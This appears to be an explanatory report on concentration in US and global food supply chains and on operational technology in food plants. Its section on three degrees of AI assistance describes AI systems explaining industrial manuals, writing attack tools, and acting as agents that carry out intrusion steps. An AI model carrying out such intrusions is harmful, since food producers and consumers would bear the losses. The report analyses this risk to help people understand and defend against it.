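# Concentration in the food supply and the risk of AI-assisted attacks on industrial control systems

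## What are food chokepoints and operational technology?

A food chokepoint is a stage, firm, site or supplier that handles so much of a product that it would be hard to replace quickly. Examples can include a slaughterhouse, a port, a warehouse, or the company that services the warehouse's refrigeration. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as opposed to the office computers that handle orders, wages and email. Food companies use it to cook, chill, mix and pack. The two subjects are connected because someone who breaks into the OT of a large plant may be able to halt production or spoil much of the food remotely, and AI systems can do part of the work of breaking in. How much food would be lost, for how long, and how much AI changes the odds are separate questions.

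### From many farms to many shops

The beef supply chain is narrow in the middle, as food supply chains usually are. More than 750,000 American farms and ranches kept beef cows in 2017, according to *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023), a study for the US Department of Agriculture. Their calves end up in feedlots, which fatten cattle on grain. There were about 27,000 feedlots in 2020, but 132 of them supplied half of all fattened cattle. Four packers, the companies that slaughter and cut up the animals, handle most of the trade. The beef then goes to thousands of shops and restaurants.

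Writers on food call this an hourglass. The Natural Farmer, an organic-farming periodical, points out that farmers face another bottleneck when they buy supplies, because a few firms dominate sales of machinery, animal medicines, farm chemicals and seed. According to MacDonald and colleagues, the two largest seed companies accounted for 72% of American maize acreage in 2018–20. In the United Kingdom, distribution to supermarkets is also concentrated. *Just in Case* (Lang, Neumann and So, 2025), a report for the National Preparedness Commission, found that 131 distribution centres supply 12,284 supermarkets. Nine retailers account for 94.5% of retail food, according to a figure from Lang quoted in Hungry Geographies' *Stockpile now* (2026).

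The middle of the supply chain is narrow mainly because of economies of scale. Bigger plants can handle each animal or tonne at a lower cost. *Unpacking the Meat Industry* (Green, 2020) describes how this worked in American meat. Large plants could afford machinery for cutting carcasses into wholesale portions, and boxed meat is cheaper to move than whole carcasses. Plants that handled a single species got more out of their equipment. Union wages in the big plants fell during the 1980s, which widened their advantage over small ones. Big plants are only cheap to run when they are full, so packers signed contracts with farmers to keep animals arriving steadily. Supermarket chains also wanted large, uniform deliveries, which only large processors could provide.

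Neither end of the chain narrows to the same degree. Cattle need land, which is spread out, and people want a shop near home.

Consumers have benefited from this concentration. Green notes that Americans spent 17% of their disposable income on food in 1960 and 9.5% in 2019, though rising incomes must explain part of the drop. But the system has become less flexible. Long contracts and each retailer's private product standards make it hard for a buyer to change suppliers at short notice, and a disruption at one large site spreads far up and down the supply chain.

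### Chokepoints, shared dependencies and slack

A site or firm is a chokepoint if nothing can replace it in time, so a large one is not necessarily a chokepoint. Whether it can be replaced depends on slack (the spare capacity, stocks and substitutes that can cover an outage). Grain keeps for months in a silo, so a mill that closes for a week may cause no shortage. There is less slack when a dairy closes, because fresh milk keeps for only days and the cows go on producing it.

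The term "single point of failure" is narrower, meaning one component whose loss alone stops the system that depends on it. A village bakery with one oven has a single point of failure, but it isn't a chokepoint because its customers can buy bread elsewhere. A very large plant with duplicate production lines and two power supplies may be a chokepoint for the whole country even if it has no obvious single point of failure.

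A shared dependency is a product or service that many separate firms use, so that one fault can affect them all at once. For example, twenty rival cold stores might all pay the same company to monitor their temperatures overnight. If that company's service fails, all twenty are in trouble together, even though they are independent businesses that could normally substitute for one another. In *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Daigle and Odd describe this pattern in Canadian agriculture, arguing that connected equipment and remote-access services have raised productivity but have also linked operators who think of themselves as separate.

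*Risks to NATO Food Security in the Age of Hybrid Threats* (Sikorsky and Cicarelli, 2026) places chokepoints along the food chain in processing, cold storage, transport and distribution. These are reasonable places to look, but whether a given stage is a chokepoint depends on its slack, which varies by product and by month. A loss of supply is a systemic disruption if it spreads beyond the firms attacked and outlasts the available slack, but most outages do not meet both conditions.

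### Concentration of firms, plants and suppliers

People who call an industry "concentrated" usually mean that a few companies own most of it. The number of plants those companies run and the number of suppliers the plants rely on matter just as much for outages. An industry can be concentrated in one of these ways but not in another.

The American chicken and beef industries both moved into much bigger plants after 1980, but ownership became far more concentrated in beef. The top four companies now process 85% of prime beef cattle but only 53% of chickens. MacDonald and colleagues say that different rates of growth are an important part of the reason. Chicken production rose from 6.4 billion pounds in 1966 to 43.4 billion in 2019, so companies could build large new plants without driving out many existing firms. Demand for beef grew slowly, and every big new plant pushed smaller ones out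 of business.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food and Beverage Manufacturing* counts 42,708 American food and drink plants in 2022. Food processing as a whole therefore looks dispersed, but the total is a poor guide to the supply of any one product, because plants as different as a tortilla bakery and a sugar refinery cannot replace each other.

Each kind of concentration exposes the food supply to a different kind of disruption. A fire closes one plant. An intruder in a company-wide computer network may stop every plant the company owns without affecting its competitors. A fault in a widely used controller, or in the service that maintains it, can affect plants at several companies.

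### Two measures of concentration

The four-firm concentration ratio is the combined market share of an industry's four largest firms. Economists usually calculate it from sales, though they can also use tonnes of flour or numbers of animals. It is easy to calculate and understand, but it ignores how the four firms divide their share. If four equal firms hold a whole market and two of them disappear, the ratio stays at 100%.

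The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does register the difference. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. The index is close to zero for a market of very many small firms and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

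Two hypothetical industries each have four leading firms that together hold 80% of the market, and twenty small firms with 1% each. In the "even" industry the four leaders are the same size, and in the "lopsided" industry one firm is much larger than the rest.

| | Even industry | Lopsided industry |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the four leaders (%) | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50, 10, 10, 10 |
| Four-firm ratio | 80% | 80% |
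| Leaders' squared shares | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| Small firms' squared shares | 20 | 20 |
| HHI | 1,620 | 2,820 |
| Justice Department band | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

Both measures exist to help judge whether firms have the power to set prices, so competition authorities would rightly worry more about the lopsided industry. The same example shows how misleading the measures can be about outages, which they were not designed to assess.

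Suppose that each leader in the even industry has a single plant, while the largest firm in the lopsided industry spreads its 50% share over ten equal plants. A fire at one of the even industry's big plants removes 20% of national output, compared with 5% for a fire at one of the largest firm's plants in the lopsided industry, so the industry with the lower index loses four times as much. If an intrusion shuts down a whole company instead, the lopsided industry can lose more, with half its output at risk compared with a fifth in the even industry. And if all 24 firms in either industry depend on the same maintenance service, a fault in that service could affect all of them, but neither measure accounts for that shared dependence.

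Neither measure accounts for spare capacity either. Suppose the even industry loses one of its 20% plants. If every plant normally runs at 80% of capacity, the others can make up the entire loss by running at full capacity, provided they can get the raw material, staff and lorries. If every plant normally runs at 95%, output falls by about 16% even with the remaining plants at full capacity.

In the United States, 90% of contract chickens are raised within 60 miles of the plant that will process them, and 77% of growers in a survey that MacDonald and colleagues cite had at most three processors to choose from. Spare capacity several states away is therefore not much use to those growers, whatever the national ratio is.

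### Operational technology in a cold store

A cold store is a large insulated warehouse for chilled or frozen food, and its refrigeration is one of the simplest examples of OT in the food industry. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, describes such systems as loops of sensors, controllers and actuators.

A room of frozen peas, for example, might have a target temperature, or set point, of −20°C. A sensor measures the air temperature and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls machinery. The PLC compares the reading with the set point and, if the air is too warm, starts a compressor and fans and opens a valve. These are the actuators, the parts that carry out the PLC's commands physically. Once the room is cold enough, the PLC shuts them off again. This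 loop runs automatically, day and night. Staff follow the process on an operator screen, where they can also see alarms and change the set point.

The sensors, the PLC, the screen and the software that links them make up an industrial control system (ICS), the OT that runs an industrial process. OT also includes other systems, such as the building's door locks and fire alarms.

Control systems in food factories often handle food safety as well as production. Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues observe that many processors have automated their food safety checks (*A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector*, 2024). A fault in those checks could lead to contaminated food rather than a stopped production line.

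The same cold store uses ordinary IT for its stock list, customer orders, invoices and lorry bookings. Losing that IT can also halt deliveries, because even if the peas stay frozen, staff can't send them out without knowing which pallet belongs to which customer. So a "cyberattack on a food company" may involve no control system at all. Ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment, can do its damage through the office systems alone.

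IT and OT need different care. The main concern for office systems is usually keeping data private and accurate, while for control systems NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process next. An office computer can restart during the workday with little disruption, but operators of industrial equipment may have to plan a stoppage days or weeks ahead. Software updates are also slow because both the vendor and the plant need to test them before installing them on running machinery. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years and OT about 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Often only one vendor can support the OT equipment, and that vendor may withdraw support if the owner installs another company's security software.

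### Why old equipment is online

Some industrial controllers are old but can be reached over a network. Early control systems were isolated and ran on specialised hardware, so their designers had little reason to worry about intruders. Some systems had no encryption or password protection. Owners later connected them to ordinary computers and networks for good commercial reasons. Managers wanted production figures at head office. A refrigeration engineer who can check an alarm from home may save a roomful of food, and a specialist vendor can support many distant sites without visiting each one. Owners often kept the old controllers when they added these connections, because they had no reason to replace the electronics on a compressor that still worked.

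*Adulterating More Than Food*, a 2019 report from the University of Minnesota, warned that many of the food industry's control systems were designed before cybersecurity was a concern and ran on outdated operating systems. It also found that companies often did not know how their control systems and their IT interacted. This makes it hard to segment a network, which means dividing it so that an intrusion in one part does not reach the others, because a company cannot separate connections it does not know it has. Some plants will have improved since 2019. The report predicted that smaller companies would suffer most, and an article by NSF, a testing and certification body, describes upgrading old systems as daunting, especially for small farms and processors.

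### Three degrees of AI assistance

An AI-assisted intrusion is unauthorised access in which an AI system did part of the work. The term covers a wide range of cases, and a news report that "hackers used AI" could refer to any of them.

In the most limited form of AI assistance, the AI only answers the attacker's questions, and the attacker does everything else. Having the AI explain a technical manual could save weeks of study for someone who has never seen an industrial refrigeration system, but a refrigeration engineer would learn little from it.

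The AI can also write or alter software that the attacker then runs. The attacker still decides how to use the software but no longer needs to be a good programmer. Daigle and Odd argue that AI is already helping attackers in both these ways, by interpreting technical documents and by adapting existing tools, and that the lower cost makes small and scattered farms worth attacking. They use this to argue that the Canadian government should act. Their claim is that AI makes attacks faster and less expensive, which leaves open how many attacks would have failed without it.

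As an agent, the AI carries out the steps itself. A person gives it a goal, and it acts, checks the result and chooses its next step, with varying levels of supervision. One intrusion can mix all three. For example, an agent might handle the office network and a human might take over at the control system.

Uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that an attacker gains from AI, compared with the same attacker without it. This comparison is difficult because finding AI-written code on a victim's computer proves that an attacker used AI, but not what that attacker could have managed alone. If a group would break into 25 out of 100 companies unaided and breaks into 30 with AI, its uplift in success is five companies, no matter how much of the work AI did on the other 25. Uplift in scale can be large even when the success rate stays the same. If AI gives a group time for a hundred attempts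 a year instead of ten, the group will break into ten times as many companies at the same success rate.

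## How concentrated is meatpacking, and what happens when plants close?

Tyson, JBS, Cargill and National Beef, known in the trade as the Big Four, slaughter about four-fifths of the grain-fattened cattle in the United States. Pork, chicken and turkey are less concentrated, and each has a partly different set of leading companies.

The table gives the four-firm ratio for each kind of animal. The figures from 2012 on come from USDA's *Packers and Stockyards Division* (2024), a report to Congress by the office that regulates the livestock trade. The 1980 figures come from MacDonald's *Concentration in U.S. Meatpacking Industry and How It Affects Competition* (2024).

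| Animals | 1980 | 2012 | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 36% | 85% | 85% | 81% |
| Cows and bulls | – | 57% | 50% | 47% |
| Hogs | 34% | 64% | 67% | 65% |
| Broiler chickens | – | 51% | 53% | 55% |
| Turkeys | – | 53% | 55% | 55% |

Steers and heifers are the young cattle that feedlots fatten for steaks and roasts. Cows and bulls are older animals from dairy and breeding herds, and much of their meat becomes mince. The poultry figures are shares of weight, and the others are shares of the number of animals.

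Almost all of the rise in beef concentration came between 1980 and 1995, when the four largest packers' share of steer and heifer purchases went from 36% to 81%. It has stayed between 80% and 90% since. Concentration in pork rose more slowly, and the four-firm share has been between 62% and 70% since 2012. The long series for poultry is a different one, from Green, and puts the four-firm share of poultry slaughter and processing at 17% in 1972 and 34% in 1992. Green's figure for meatpacking as a whole rose from 26% to 50% over the same twenty years, but this understates the rise in beef because it combines beef with pork.

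Plant size explains much of this concentration. The average beef plant owned by a top-four firm handled 417,000 cattle in 1980 and more than a million in 2002, according to MacDonald. The share of hogs going through plants that handled at least a million a year rose from 38% in 1977 to nearly 90% in 1997.

Meatpacking was also concentrated in the early 1900s, when a "Meat Trust" of five packers dominated the trade, according to *Livestock and Poultry* (2024) by Farm Action, a group that campaigns against corporate power in farming. After Congress passed the Packers and Stockyards Act in 1921 and smaller plants opened near the farms, the top four packers' share fell to 26% for cattle and 33% for hogs by 1963. Comparisons with the 1960s or 1970s therefore use a baseline from when the industry was near its least concentrated.

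Steer and heifer slaughter scored 1,878 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index in 2019 and 1,687 in 2021. USDA called the market moderately concentrated, using guidelines that set the threshold for "highly concentrated" at 2,500. The Justice Department's threshold is now 1,800, so the 2019 market would count as highly concentrated and the 2021 market would fall just short. USDA attributes the drop after 2019 to the pandemic, which disrupted the major plants.

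Like chicken growers, ranchers and hog farmers have few local buyers. In most parts of the country they have two to four, according to MacDonald.

Meatpacking is even more concentrated in some other countries. In Canada, two of the same companies, Cargill and JBS, have long slaughtered most of the cattle. In Denmark, one company, Danish Crown, slaughters most of the pigs. Farmers own Danish Crown as a cooperative, which should ease concerns about a packer underpaying its suppliers but doesn't make plant outages less disruptive.

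### A few dozen plants

Faunalytics' *Food Security And The Size Of Meatpacking Plants*, a summary of work by the economists Meilin Ma and Jayson Lusk, reports that the 22 largest beef plants, 3.3% of the total, handled 71.7% of federally inspected cattle in 2019. Fifteen pork plants, 2.6% of the total, handled 61.9% of pigs that year.

The beef figure has barely changed. In WLJ's *U.S. beef packing industry structure*, Derrell Peel, a livestock economist at Oklahoma State University, counted 937 federally inspected plants in 2025. Eleven of them, each handling more than a million cattle a year, accounted for 47.3% of all cattle slaughtered. A breakdown by size in Oklahoma Farm Report shows seven plants in the next size class, which brings the share of the top 18 to 63.7%. If the next four plants are average for the class below that, the top 22 account for about 69%.

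At the other end, 888 small plants together handled 7.1% of the cattle. The number of inspected plants fell from 1,031 in 1991 to 626 in 2007 and has since risen by half, mostly because of interest in small plants. During that growth, small plants' share of slaughter rose by about three percentage points. The number of new plants is therefore a poor guide to how much slaughter could move elsewhere if a big plant stopped operating.

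### Why farmers and shoppers lose together

When a slaughterhouse stops operating, cattle owners pay for more feed, more care and more interest on borrowed money while they wait (Bullard, 2026, *As cattle markets continue to disappear, Washington must act*). If they send the cattle to a plant further away, they pay for freight, and the animals lose weight on the road, which the trade calls shrink. Bullard runs R-CALF USA, a ranchers' group hostile to the large packers, but these costs are not in dispute. Chicken and pig farmers have even less time, because their barns are full and the next batch of young animals is already on its way.

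When plants close, shops run short of meat. Fresh meat keeps for only days or weeks, so nobody holds a large reserve, and supermarkets bid against each other for what the remaining plants produce. The price of cattle falls while the price of beef rises. Economists measure the gap with the farm-to-wholesale spread, which is the wholesale value of the meat and by-products from an animal minus what the packer paid for the animal. The spread covers the packer's costs and profit, so it can widen when either grows.

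The effect of a plant closure depends on how full the plants were beforehand. Suppose farmers have 100 cattle ready each week and the industry can slaughter 105. If a fire cuts that capacity to 95, five cattle are left over each week, and after eight weeks 40 are waiting. When the plant reopens, the industry can slaughter only five extra a week, so clearing the backlog takes another eight weeks unless crews work weekends. If the industry could have slaughtered 120 to begin with, the same fire would cause no backlog.

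### The 2019 fire in Kansas

On 9 August 2019 a fire shut a Tyson beef plant in Kansas that handled about 6,000 cattle a day, roughly 6% of national slaughter. *Understanding the Tyson Lexington Plant Closure* (Dennis and Smith, 2025) reports that the average price of fattened cattle across the five main cattle-feeding areas had fallen 5% after one week, 9.6% after four and 10.9% after five. Wholesale beef prices rose at the same time, as retailers hurried to buy before Labor Day.

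Prices also fell beyond the plant's immediate area. In the fifth week they were down 9.1% in Kansas and 11.4% in Nebraska. Buyers and sellers everywhere were trying to guess whether the plant would reopen and whether other plants could take its cattle in the meantime.

Tyson had announced by late October that it would rebuild, and the plant was fully working again in December. Dennis and Smith estimate that cattle prices recovered in about two months, but by their weekly figures it took somewhat longer. The average price was still down 4.3% in the eighth week and was up 0.7% in the twelfth. Either way, prices recovered before the plant was fully working again, which suggests that the rest of the industry had taken in most of the displaced cattle. These are before-and-after comparisons, and cattle prices move for other reasons over three months, so the fire may not explain all of the fall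 or the rebound.

At most, shoppers paid higher prices for a few weeks. This was not a systemic disruption as defined here, because slack in the supply chain made up for the lost production.

### The COVID-19 closures of 2020

The industry ran out of spare capacity the next spring. Green reports that 115 American meat and poultry plants recorded a total of more than 4,900 COVID-19 cases between 9 and 27 April 2020. Large processors shut plants, and retailers including Kroger and Costco limited how much meat each customer could buy. On 28 April, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to keep plants open.

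Faunalytics puts the loss at 40% of processing capacity for eight weeks, which is probably closer to the peak loss than the average. A 40% loss for eight weeks would cut a year's output by about 6% if nobody made it up later, but packers reporting to USDA slaughtered about as many hogs in 2020 (131.0 million) as in 2019 (130.8 million). Either the average loss was smaller or the plants caught up by the end of the year, and quite possibly both.

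A good annual total did not help farmers whose barns were full in May. Some killed and buried animals they could not get slaughtered, while wholesale meat prices rose sharply. The meat from those animals was lost, even though the plants later filled with others.

The 2020 disruption was much worse than the 2019 fire, partly because of its size and partly because it affected many plants at once. After the fire, every other plant in the country could still take cattle. In 2020, the same illness was spreading through the workforces of plants that would normally have covered for each other, and belonging to rival companies did not protect them. The illness acted much like a shared dependency. Ransomware also stopped several plants at once at JBS in 2021, but those plants had the same owner.

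### Lost capacity or market power?

When cattle prices fall while beef prices rise, ranchers tend to suspect the packers of taking advantage. One dispute is about the jump in the spread between cattle and beef prices when a plant stops, and the other is about a wider spread that began after 2015 and persisted even when plants were running normally.

On the first, economists mostly blame lost capacity. Dennis and Smith rely on a computer model of the beef industry that Moschini and Smith published in 2025. In that model, the effect of losing a plant depends mainly on how full the other plants are. If they are nearly full, processing an extra animal means overtime and more wear on the machinery, so packers offer less for it. If they have room, the price may hardly change. Dennis and Smith conclude that capacity matters more than market power, but Smith co-wrote both works, so they amount to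 one piece of evidence.

Ma and Lusk (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a separate model in *Concentration and Resilience in the U.S. Meat Supply Chains*. They found that a higher risk of shutdowns widens the gap between farm and retail prices even as packers' profits fall, whatever the structure of the industry. A wide gap after an outage therefore doesn't prove profiteering. Because the model assumes that each packer decides how much to process without colluding with the others, it shows that an outage alone can widen the gap, but not whether packers ever widen it further.

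The longer-running dispute is harder to settle. MacDonald points out that the spread showed no lasting increase between 1980 and 2015, although the four-firm ratio more than doubled. Studies from the 1990s and 2000s mostly found that packers used some market power to pay less for cattle. But bigger plants had also cut costs, which made beef cheaper and increased demand for cattle. That demand raised cattle prices by more than the packers' market power lowered them.

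After 2015 the spread rose to two or three times its earlier average, and wages and other plant costs explain only a small part of that. The number of large buyers had hardly changed, but spare capacity had shrunk. In 2015 the industry had the designed capacity to slaughter about 8% more cattle than it did. By 2016 packers were adding extra weekday and Saturday shifts. A packer with a half-empty line will pay well for another fifty cattle, because the building and the crew cost nearly the same either way. Once the line is full, the packer no longer has that reason to outbid rivals.

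MacDonald concludes that high concentration and tight capacity together let packers pay less. He does not say how much of the increase each caused, and I doubt it can be divided cleanly between them.

A few companies decide how much meatpacking capacity there is, and rivals can't quickly add more because a new plant that handles 1,500 cattle a day costs around $300 million. Groups of ranchers and feedlot owners have begun investing that kind of money to build their own plants, and MacDonald also takes this as a sign of weak competition.

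Some cattle producers allege in court that packers agreed to buy and slaughter fewer cattle. Bullard, who wants a federal investigation, accepts that the allegation still needs proof. In November 2025 President Trump said the Justice Department was investigating whether meatpackers had conspired to raise prices (Farm Policy News, *Tyson Closing Major Beef Processing Plant in Nebraska*, 2025).

### The closures of 2025 and 2026

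By then there was a shortage of cattle. Years of drought had shrunk the national herd to its smallest size since about 1950, and the government had stopped imports of Mexican cattle to keep out the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh. High Plains Journal's *Beef packers adjusting to low cattle inventory* reported 28.3 million beef cows in August 2026. Packers slaughtered 29.3 million cattle of all kinds in 2025, 13% fewer than in 2022.

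Plants were now competing for cattle, which raised their costs. Tyson spent nearly $2 billion more on cattle in its 2025 financial year, and its beef business lost $426 million. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the big packers can set cattle prices as they like, but they fit MacDonald's account of what happens when packers have spare capacity.

On 21 November 2025, Tyson said that it would permanently close a Nebraska plant able to slaughter almost 5,000 cattle a day and cut a Texas plant from two shifts to one. Fortune (2025) put the combined loss at 7–9% of national beef capacity, nominally at least as large as the loss from the Kansas fire. On the next trading day, live cattle futures (contracts for later delivery) fell by the maximum that the exchange allows. Dennis and Smith found that prices had largely recovered within three weeks.

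The contrast with 2019 supports the capacity explanation. Plants normally run at 83–95% of capacity, but in 2025 they generally ran below 85% and at times as low as 80%. The Nebraska plant was handling 3,600 to 3,700 cattle a day before it closed, according to an analyst in AgWeb's *Too Many Plants, Not Enough Cattle*. The comparison is imperfect because Tyson announced the closure two months ahead, while a fire comes without warning.

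More closures followed in August 2026. JBS ended slaughter at a Pennsylvania plant that could process 2,000 cattle a day. Tyson closed an Illinois plant that could process 3,000 a day and put another plant up for sale. R-CALF USA estimated that the three largest packers had cut capacity by 14,000 to 16,000 cattle a day since 2025, equal to 18–20% of the daily slaughter of fattened cattle in 2025, according to AgriNews' *Tyson shutters Illinois beef facility* (2026).

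That estimate is too high as a measure of permanent closures. It includes a Cargill plant in Colorado, with a capacity of 4,000 a day, that had stopped only because of a labour dispute. *Cargill workers vote to end dispute that idled US beef plant* (Polansek, 2026) reports that workers voted to end the dispute on 17 August. The top of the range also appears to include the plant that Tyson was trying to sell, which a buyer might keep open. The three plants that closed permanently had a combined capacity of about 10,000 a day, or roughly 13% of R-CALF's baseline. Plants opened since 2020 have added 4,900 a day.

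Tyson says it can slaughter a similar number of cattle at its remaining sites, in which case shoppers may notice little. Bullard replies that this doesn't help a rancher whose nearest buyer has gone. He suspects a vicious circle in which a shortage of cattle justifies closing plants, and the loss of buyers then discourages ranchers from rebuilding their herds. The closures have also removed some of the spare capacity that kept the effects of the Nebraska shutdown mild. An idle line costs its owner money every week, and no packer earns anything for keeping one ready in case a competitor's plant burns down.

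## How concentrated are grain handling and fertilizer production?

Grain companies have far more spare storage than meatpackers have spare slaughter capacity, because farmers harvest a field once a year and the crop has to feed people all year. A handful of companies also dominate the grain trade, but the rivers, ports and straits they all use are tighter bottlenecks. Fertilizer comes from fewer places than grain does, and in 2026 the war with Iran cut off much of the supply from one of the most important of those places.

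### From the elevator to the ship

In North America, farmers usually take newly harvested grain by lorry to a country elevator, a group of tall silos near the fields. A belt of buckets lifts the grain to the top, from where it can run down into any bin or railway wagon. Staff weigh and grade the grain, dry it if damp, and mix it with other farmers' grain of the same grade. Trains, barges and lorries then carry some of it to flour mills, animal-feed mills and crushing plants, which separate soybeans into oil and meal. Much of the rest goes to an export terminal, a far larger elevator at a port, which may load 60,000 tonnes into a single ship.

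Conveyors, dryers and scales at these sites use the same sort of controllers as a cold store's compressors. Grain is much easier to reroute than meat, though. One lot of wheat can replace another of the same grade, so a mill whose usual elevator has stopped can buy elsewhere, and a trader can often fill a contract from a different port or country.

### Who trades the world's grain

ADM, Bunge, Cargill and Louis Dreyfus, known by their initials as the ABCDs, have long led the international grain trade. *The role of commodity traders in shaping agricultural markets* (Linnaeus Tannor, 2024), a note for the European Parliament, cites analysts' estimates that the four companies handle 70–90% of the world grain trade, or 50–60% of the trade in cereals, oilseeds and protein crops together. The exact share is unknown because reporting rules differ between countries and private companies disclose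 less.

The higher range is probably out of date. According to UkrAgroConsult's *Four companies control half of the world's agricultural trade*, the four companies had a 70–90% share a decade earlier, before rivals such as China's COFCO International grew. The table uses UkrAgroConsult's estimates for 2022, when world trade was about 920 million tonnes, and adds a figure from Farm Policy News for the grain handler Viterra.

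| Company | Million tonnes, 2022 | Share of world trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cargill | 217 | 24% |
| Bunge | 142 | 15% |
| COFCO International | 127 | 14% |
| Viterra | 102 | 11% |
| ADM | 100 | 11% |
| Louis Dreyfus | 83 | 9% |

The four-firm ratio was 64% on these figures. Bunge completed its merger with Viterra in July 2025, and treating them as one company raises the ratio to 75%. Assuming the remaining traders are all small, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from about 1,300 to 1,650, which still counts as moderately concentrated. ETC Group (2026), which campaigns against corporate power in farming, puts the combined share of the ABCDs and COFCO at 70–80%. The table gives 73% for the same five companies before the merger.

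All these shares are probably somewhat too high. Traders sell cargoes to one another, so some tonnes are counted twice, and part of what they handle never crosses a border. COFCO's total also includes fruit. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, calls the industry opaque, and outsiders can do little more than estimate.

Since merging with Viterra, Bunge has 125 crushing and refining plants, 55 port terminals and more than 350 grain stores. A fire at any one of them would remove very little of the company's capacity, let alone the world's. Before the merger, a network intrusion that stopped Bunge's operations would have left Viterra's terminals free to take the business. If the company connects the two networks, a single intrusion might stop both.

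World market shares are also a poor guide to how many buyers a particular farmer can reach. Viterra was Canada's largest grain handler when it and Bunge announced their merger in 2023. The Competition Bureau reviewed the merger's effect on competition, and Transport Canada separately reviewed its effect on transport and supply chains (Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, *Question Period Note*, 2025). Growers and ranchers who supply meatpackers also have few local buyers, but grain farmers can store their crop and wait for a better price.

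### Ports, rivers and straits

Rival traders use the same waterways. In *Chokepoints and Vulnerabilities in Global Food Trade*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, Bailey and Wellesley (2017) identified 14 major chokepoints for traded food. Eight are straits and canals, three are on coasts, and three are inland transport networks. They include the Panama and Suez canals, the Turkish Straits, the Straits of Malacca, and the waterways and railways of the United States (Chatham House, *'Chokepoints' in the Global Food Trade*, 2017).

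More than half of internationally traded grain has to pass through at least one of the 14 chokepoints, and more than 10% depends on a maritime chokepoint with no workable alternative route. These are shares of trade, and Wellesley (2017) estimated that only about a quarter of the world's wheat, maize and soy crosses a border. Roughly an eighth of the crop therefore goes through a chokepoint, and about 2.5% has no workable alternative route. That is a small part of world production but a large part of the diet in some importing countries. Wellesley estimated that a billion people depend on trade for their food.

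The study's shipping figures run only to 2015, so the shares will have changed, but it is still the standard count. Newer evidence comes mainly from tracking ships. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the data company AXSMarine now use the position signals that ships broadcast to follow fertilizer cargoes through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. This method misses a voyage if the crew switches the signal off.

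Counting chokepoints one at a time can also be misleading, because the route around one may be disrupted at the same time. The International Fertilizer Association (IFA, 2026) points out that the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea were both under stress in 2026. Saudi Arabia can avoid Hormuz by shipping some goods from its west coast, but ships loading there have to use the Red Sea.

When a shipping route closes, most grain travels farther and costs more to ship. If there is no other route, the grain stays in storage, and importers buy from another exporting region if they can afford to.

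A cyberattack on a port's booking system or loading equipment might delay ships for days or weeks, but it could not close a strait as missiles and mines can. A cyberattack alone seems unlikely to block a major sea route for months, because crews and harbour staff can fall back on radio, paper and manual controls, though they would move fewer ships.

### Why harvest uses up the slack

Storage helps the grain supply chain absorb stoppages, but how much it helps depends on the time of year. An elevator might take in 20,000 tonnes a week during a five-week harvest, then ship 2,000 tonnes a week for the next fifty. A one-week stoppage outside harvest would delay 2,000 tonnes of shipments, and customers would draw on their own stocks. During harvest, the same stoppage would leave farmers needing somewhere else to put 20,000 tonnes.

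Farmers who cannot use their usual elevator can store grain in bins on the farm, take it to an elevator further away, or heap it on the ground under a tarpaulin. But damp grain has to be dried soon or it heats up and goes mouldy, and a ripe crop left standing in the field may be exposed to bad weather. Lorries and railway wagons are also busiest at harvest. Spare handling capacity is therefore lowest then, even though the amount of grain in store is about to reach its highest level of the year.

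Most of the reserve stock is whole grain. Bakeries usually store much less flour than mills store wheat, so losing a large flour mill would affect its customers sooner than losing an elevator would. Other mills would need spare capacity to replace the lost output.

AMIS (2025), an international body that monitors farm markets, reported in December 2025, before the war, that world markets were well supplied and that rice and wheat were cheaper than a year earlier. A stoppage of a few weeks at one trading company would have had little effect on that supply.

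Transport routes are thus the main bottleneck for grain, followed by individual companies. Ransomware has already hit grain cooperatives, and a company-wide intrusion at a large trader could strand cargoes and delay payments to farmers. But the grain would still be available once the company restored its computers. To cause a lasting shortage, an attack would have to stop many rival companies from moving grain for months.

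### Three nutrients with separate supply chains

Crops need nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and none can replace another. Producers sell phosphorus as phosphate and potassium as potash. In the next table, the shares of fertilizer use and of trade through Hormuz come from IFA. The mining shares are based on two US Geological Survey data sheets, Jasinski's *Phosphate Rock* (2026) and *Potash* (2026). The company shares come from Kubik (2026), who testified to the US Senate on behalf of maize growers. Growers want cheaper fertilizer, so they have reason to emphasize concentration, but the leading companies' dominance is well known.

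| | Nitrogen | Phosphate | Potash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world fertilizer use, 2025–26 | 57.5% | 23.0% | 19.6% |
| Main inputs | Natural gas, air | Phosphate rock, sulfur, ammonia | Mined or evaporated salts |
| Leading sources, 2025 | Wherever gas is cheap | China 44%, Morocco 14%, US 8%, Russia 6% of rock | Canada 31%, Russia 20%, China 13%, Belarus 12% |
| Trade that normally passes Hormuz | 34% of urea, 23% of ammonia | 18% of the two main products | None |
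| Largest suppliers' share of US market | 75% (four firms) | 70–80% (one firm) | 90–100% (two firms) |

### Nitrogen and natural gas

Nitrogen fertilizer starts as ammonia. A plant reacts natural gas, which is mostly methane, with steam to get hydrogen. It then combines the hydrogen with nitrogen from the air at high pressure:

CH₄ + 2H₂O → CO₂ + 4H₂

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Manufacturers turn much of the ammonia into urea, a solid that is easier to ship and spread. Making ammonia also produces roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of ammonia, and some plants clean and sell the gas.

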